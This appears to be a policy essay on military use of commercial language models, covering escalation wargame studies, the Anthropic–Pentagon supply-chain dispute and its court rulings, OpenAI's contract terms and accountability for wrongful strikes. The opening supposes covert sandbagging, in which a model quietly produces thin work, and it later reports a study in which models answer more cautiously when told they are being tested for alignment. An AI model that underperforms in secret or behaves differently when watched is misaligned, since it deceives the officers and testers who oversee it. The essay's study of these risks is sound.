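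Nobody has reported a model covertly underperforming in military work, but it would be hard to notice. If a model openly refuses a task, an officer can do the job another way, but an officer who receives a thin summary can't tell whether the evidence was thin or the model left out the best of it. A single output can't settle the question, so testers would have to give the model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and compare the results.

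Suppressing refusals could make this worse. The Intercept obtained two documents indicating that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model declined military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said the documents were drafts released in error and that the final contract has no such provision. Commanders have obvious reasons to want a model that follows orders, but if training removes the refusals without removing their cause, the model may do some of the tasks badly instead of declining them.

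### Can a general-purpose model meet a safety standard?

Heidy Khlaaf and her colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the AI industry, argue that commercial models should not be used in critical military systems. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill, as with an aircraft's flight controls. Engineers specify what such a system must do and under which conditions, and independent assessors check the evidence that it fails rarely enough. A model that will answer any question has no such specification, so nobody can list the conditions to test.

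In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, published soon after the July 2025 contracts, Khlaaf said that the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds. She considers them a greater security risk than models built for the military, partly because of their web-scale training data. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with two colleagues, argues that commercial models give an enemy more ways to attack the military systems that use them. Khlaaf also sees a risk in using the models for office work, because small errors in routine documents can carry over into intelligence and then into decisions.

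Researchers outside AI Now partly agree. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues wrote that nobody can yet guarantee how a leading language model will behave, because the mathematical methods for proving a system's behavior work only on small systems built for one task.

Defenders of military use reply that the Pentagon can approve a particular use without certifying the model for everything. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar case, calling for a clear scope for each system and training for its users. A model might only flag old database entries for a person to recheck. A false alarm would then waste a few minutes, and a missed entry would leave the database no worse than before, as long as nobody assumed that unflagged entries were accurate. For the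 warehouse summary, the software could reject any claim that doesn't link to a record, and testers could plant hidden instructions in practice files to see how the model responds.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, takes roughly this position. He was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the CDAO. He told DefenseScoop that he was "all for" experimenting with the models, but that operational use requires confidence in them, which should come from the companies' own test results and separate government testing. He thought the government could do far more if it had access to a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Anthropic told the outlet that it does not share its weights. The CDAO would not explain how it had vetted the models and referred instead to "risk management practices", which Shanahan called a missed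 opportunity.

Companies' claims about their own models need the same outside checking. Anthropic also said that Claude was the model least likely to hallucinate, citing a ranking called MASK. But MASK is designed to measure whether a model lies under pressure, not whether it gets facts wrong.

The case for narrow uses is persuasive where someone can easily check the result, as with a translation or a list of stale files. It is much weaker for ranking targets or recommending a plan, where there is no known correct answer to check against. Developers of military language models mostly measure tactical success and pay less attention to legal and ethical limits, according to *WARBENCH* (2026), which presents a test for such systems. Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release also leaves little time for the testing that the case for narrow uses depends on. Khlaaf is right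 that nobody has publicly shown a frontier model to be dependable enough for choosing targets. That is a good reason not to use the models for targeting until someone does, but it doesn't justify banning them from translating documents.

Grok is the most disputed of the models. In July 2025, days before its maker, xAI, won a Pentagon contract, it publicly praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf blamed xAI's change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, and said the incident showed how easily a company or an adversary can tilt a model's answers. A copy on an isolated network is better protected from sudden changes, but that doesn't show that xAI checks its changes properly before releasing them. The Pentagon has since cleared Grok for sensitive data, which concerns security more than accuracy, and Emil Michael has praised its speed. Neither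 Grok's critics nor its supporters have published a test of it on military tasks, so outsiders can judge it only by the July incident and Michael's praise.

### What simulated wars show about advice

Strategic advice is especially hard to grade, so researchers have studied it through games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each. All five escalated at the start, even in a neutral scenario where no country had attacked another. In that scenario, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear strikes for about 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof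 of concept, and the models are now obsolete. However, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Where the models differed from the experts, they were sometimes more aggressive. Describing all the simulated advisers as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The advisers also hardly ever argued with one another, which is a serious flaw in a planning tool because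 staffs hold such discussions to bring out disagreement.

The most alarming results come from a more recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), which set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another, and against copies of themselves, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games lasting 329 turns in all. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models could also make any of eight concessions, from a token gesture to full surrender, but none ever did. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with a deadline. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent move, which was escalated by a rule that randomly made moves more violent.

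Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates with a different design. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of these choices were threats. Payne's players had many turns to escalate and could lose the game, which probably explains much of the difference. The benchmark's results on consistency may be more useful to a military. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, shuffling the order of the options, it gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the crisis questions. A commander who asks only once therefore can't tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

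Simulated games may be weak evidence of the advice a real commander would get. Payne describes his scenarios as "deliberately artificial". The models had to act as national leaders and pick from a menu, whereas a staff officer would ask a model for options and then argue about them with colleagues. None of these studies gave a commander a model's advice and measured what the commander did next.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) call restrictions premature in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They reran part of the 2024 experiment with one small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by up to 48%, and instructing it to think first about de-escalation cut the score by 57%. They didn't measure whether the simulated countries still achieved their aims. If fewer than 50 added words can lower the score, careless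 wording could presumably raise it.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score dropped and the average fell to 7.3. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, but an official who runs an openly labelled safety test may see a more cautious model than the officer who uses it later. Testers should therefore make their questions look like ordinary work.

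### Nuclear command

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this together in November 2024.

That commitment would prohibit a model from launching missiles on its own, but it would allow a model to turn radar and satellite data into a warning or draft the options a president sees, even though a president with minutes to decide may have little else to go on. Unlike the joint statement, Biden's October 2024 framework also required a human in the steps critical to informing the president's decision. But that person could still just pass on what the model wrote.

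In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more, and ground radar showed nothing, so he correctly reported a false alarm. An officer who received a single fluent assessment that merged the satellite and radar readings would find it harder to notice that they disagreed. Showing the officer the separate readings would preserve that check, but the joint statement by Biden and Xi does not require it.

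## Who should set the limits, and who answers for the result?

Someone must have the power to impose any safeguard on a military model, whether it is a testing rule or a ban on one kind of use. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who had that power for Claude. Two federal courts have since ruled differently on the Pentagon's response.

### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's deadline

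The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the undisputed facts Judge Rita Lin set out there, the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026 its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

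Amodei told Emil Michael that he thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He said he objected to surveillance mainly because existing law was not written to address kinds of monitoring that AI makes possible.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security and that lets the government exclude the supplier. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that the military can't do without it.

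Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. Michael emailed Amodei that same morning about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

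The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The deadline passed at the start of September, before the switch was complete.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based his designations of Anthropic on two laws that define the risk differently. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, among other things. Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears cases under the 2018 law.

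On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, and its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked, but objected to the penalties it added. Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, and the second designation was still in force.

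The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. That operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

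The majority didn't think Anthropic meant any harm, but it held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had argued that it can't reach a model once it is deployed. The judges replied that the company would train future versions, and that the department couldn't use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also rejected the free-speech claim because they thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

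Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts done by deception. Anthropic had openly stated its terms and stood by them. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

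The two courts disagree less about the wording of the laws than the results suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and "any person" plainly covers more people than "an adversary". They do disagree about motive, since Lin saw retaliation where the majority saw a failed negotiation. The majority's reading is also very broad. Every frontier model refuses some requests because its maker trained it to, so under it any laboratory could "deny" the military a function. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to pressure suppliers.

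On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse expects it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

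### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Hegseth's order. It said its models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions about people. The first two resemble Anthropic's limits, but the contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. It bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so it adds no such requirement for weapons those rules don't cover.

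After criticism, some of it from its own staff, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. This is stricter than allowing "any lawful use", although the word "intentionally" leaves room for information collected by accident. OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later policy changes wouldn't loosen the limits.

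OpenAI relies on its filters, its cleared engineers and the model's refusals to enforce these limits. A clause requiring "minimal refusal rates", like the one in the drafts that The Intercept obtained, would make those refusals a much weaker protection. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract has such a clause, but outsiders can't check while its oversight section is redacted.

### Should officials or companies decide?

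Michael argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law. He told CBS News that at some level people have to trust their military to do the right thing. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argued that even a rule everyone would accept, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, depends on who counts as a civilian and who is innocent. In his view, a company that writes and interprets the rule ends up making policy on questions that voters never gave it the authority to decide.

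Their practical worry is that an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer a call. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful uses.

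One problem with letting officials set the limits is that "lawful" can cover a great deal. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it didn't think the ruling stopped it from buying location data from brokers without a warrant. A few analysts can work through only a limited amount of this data, but a model could combine it into a profile of nearly anyone.

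Secrecy makes this worse. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years with the approval of a secret court, and officials believed, or at least maintained, that this was lawful. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, leaked documents about it. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that the law had never authorised it.

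Anthropic argues that a supplier may decide what it sells, because a maker knows where its product fails and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Anthropic's lawyers similarly told the appeals judges that a department that distrusts Claude can choose not to buy it. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the Pentagon's response looked like retaliation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of retired senior officers, filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

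This is a persuasive defence of the right to refuse a sale, but a less persuasive way to protect the public. Nobody elected Amodei, and companies change their policies, as Google and OpenAI did when they dropped their bans on military work. The Pentagon can also turn to a competitor when one company refuses. When Anthropic kept its two limits, the military moved its work to models sold on broader terms.

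### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A case from Israel shows what a company's limits can achieve. In August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some of their sources said the unit had used the recordings to choose bombing targets. Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's contracts with the Israeli military for more than a year, and that month some of them occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith.

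Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

The terms had some effect, but only after journalists discovered the use. Microsoft relied on its own business records and said it had not looked at the customer's data. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The withdrawal ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but probably did little to stop the surveillance. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

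Michael could fairly cite the same case, since Microsoft, an American company, withdrew services from an ally's intelligence agency during a war. Microsoft could do so because it ran the servers. Anthropic couldn't have cut off access to Claude on a classified network, and Lin found that the government no longer disputed this.

### Depending on a supplier

The Pentagon's dependence on a laboratory takes longer to appear. An isolated copy of a model keeps working, but it becomes outdated, and only its maker can train the next version. Lin noted that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it, so a maker would have trouble slipping in a change that noticeably degraded the model. But testing doesn't ensure that the company will deliver a new version.

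The obvious remedy is to have several suppliers, which the eight agreements of May 2026 partly provide. If one laboratory withdraws, staff can switch to another's model, but they have to retest every tool they built on the old one, which is part of why the move from Claude took so long. The alternatives may also share weaknesses, since laboratories train on much of the same web text and many run on Nvidia chips. And the government hasn't found it easy to do without Anthropic entirely. In April, weeks after the ban, the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, the company's new model for finding security flaws, according to news reports cited by Lin.

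Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight could not take this shape in Europe. European governments worry instead that Washington or an American company could cut them off. France signed a framework agreement in January 2026 that gives its armed forces access to models from Mistral, a French laboratory, running on French infrastructure. Mistral has also worked since 2025 on defence models with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software.

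A national supplier protects a country from foreign vetoes, but it doesn't settle who sets the limits at home. Mistral could refuse a French request just as Anthropic refused an American one. Europe also gets weaker models in exchange for this independence, and Mistral still trains on American chips. A government is in a stronger position if it holds a model's weights and has the right to retrain it, whichever country the maker comes from.

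### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

Suppose American forces bomb the wrong building after a model drafted the target summary. The Pentagon's law of war manual places legal duties on people, not weapons, so an inquiry has to examine the role of everyone who took part in the decision.

The officer who approved the summary knows which records they opened and how long they took, but can't see why the model left out a clinic. An honest mistake is generally not a war crime, so if the officer followed a procedure that allowed a minute for each target, a prosecution would probably fail and would not address the main cause.

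A commander must take feasible precautions to verify a target, and courts judge the decision on the information reasonably available at the time. Commanders won't know how a model reached its answer, but they know, or can find out, how fast their staff are working and whether anyone has tested the model for the task. The officials who approved the model for targeting also know these things or can find them out. When staff had no real chance to check the model's output, the commander and those officials should answer for the result.

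The contractor's software may hold the best evidence, because it can log which files it retrieved and how old they were. After the Minab strike, Palantir argued that the underlying data wasn't its responsibility. That defence is reasonable if someone else had the job of checking the data's age, but not if everyone assumed another party was doing it.

A laboratory knows how it trained and tested its model but often knows little about how the model was used afterward. So Amodei's statement that he didn't know whether Claude was used in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren is believable. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score that Anthropic can't read. Anthropic therefore could hardly have detected a breach of its two limits. A laboratory can still be at fault for hiding test results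 or overstating what its model can do.

Victims would struggle to sue either company in an American court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. This defense fits a general-purpose model poorly because nobody writes precise specifications for one, but some courts have also blocked claims arising from combat. Under international law, the United States is responsible for its forces' violations whether a person or a program made the mistake. To learn from a mistake, investigators would need the prompt, the retrieved records, the model's answer and the time each reviewer spent, but no public rule requires the military to keep all of these.

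### What Congress, the Pentagon and treaties require

Congress could write the limits into law. That would meet Luckey's objection to rule by executives, bind every supplier, and let courts enforce the limits. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. Senator Adam Schiff said he was drafting a similar bill. Neither proposal had become law by early December, when Congress was still working on the annual defence bill, through which such rules usually pass.

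For now the main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires realistic testing and that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, so Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare was stricter than existing policy, and allowing "any lawful use" would have removed that limit. The directive also barely covers models that only recommend targets.

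International commitments are broader and weaker. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train users to avoid automation bias, define each system's uses and test it throughout its life. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding and China hasn't endorsed it. The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, have lost support from the largest powers. About 60 countries, including the United States, backed the 2024 document in Seoul. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the United States and China did not. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, require consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty.

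The existing law of war requires states to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions when they attack, with or without AI. These duties cover the attack itself, not how much of the thinking a commander may leave to a machine.

Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, repeated the position. Catholic theologians also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Francis held that the decision to kill belongs to a person who can grasp what it means, so his objection would stand even if models became more reliable, whereas Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would weaken. Francis's principle permits a model to summarise evidence for a commander, but it is hard to reconcile with a commander approving the model's targets too quickly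 to consider them.
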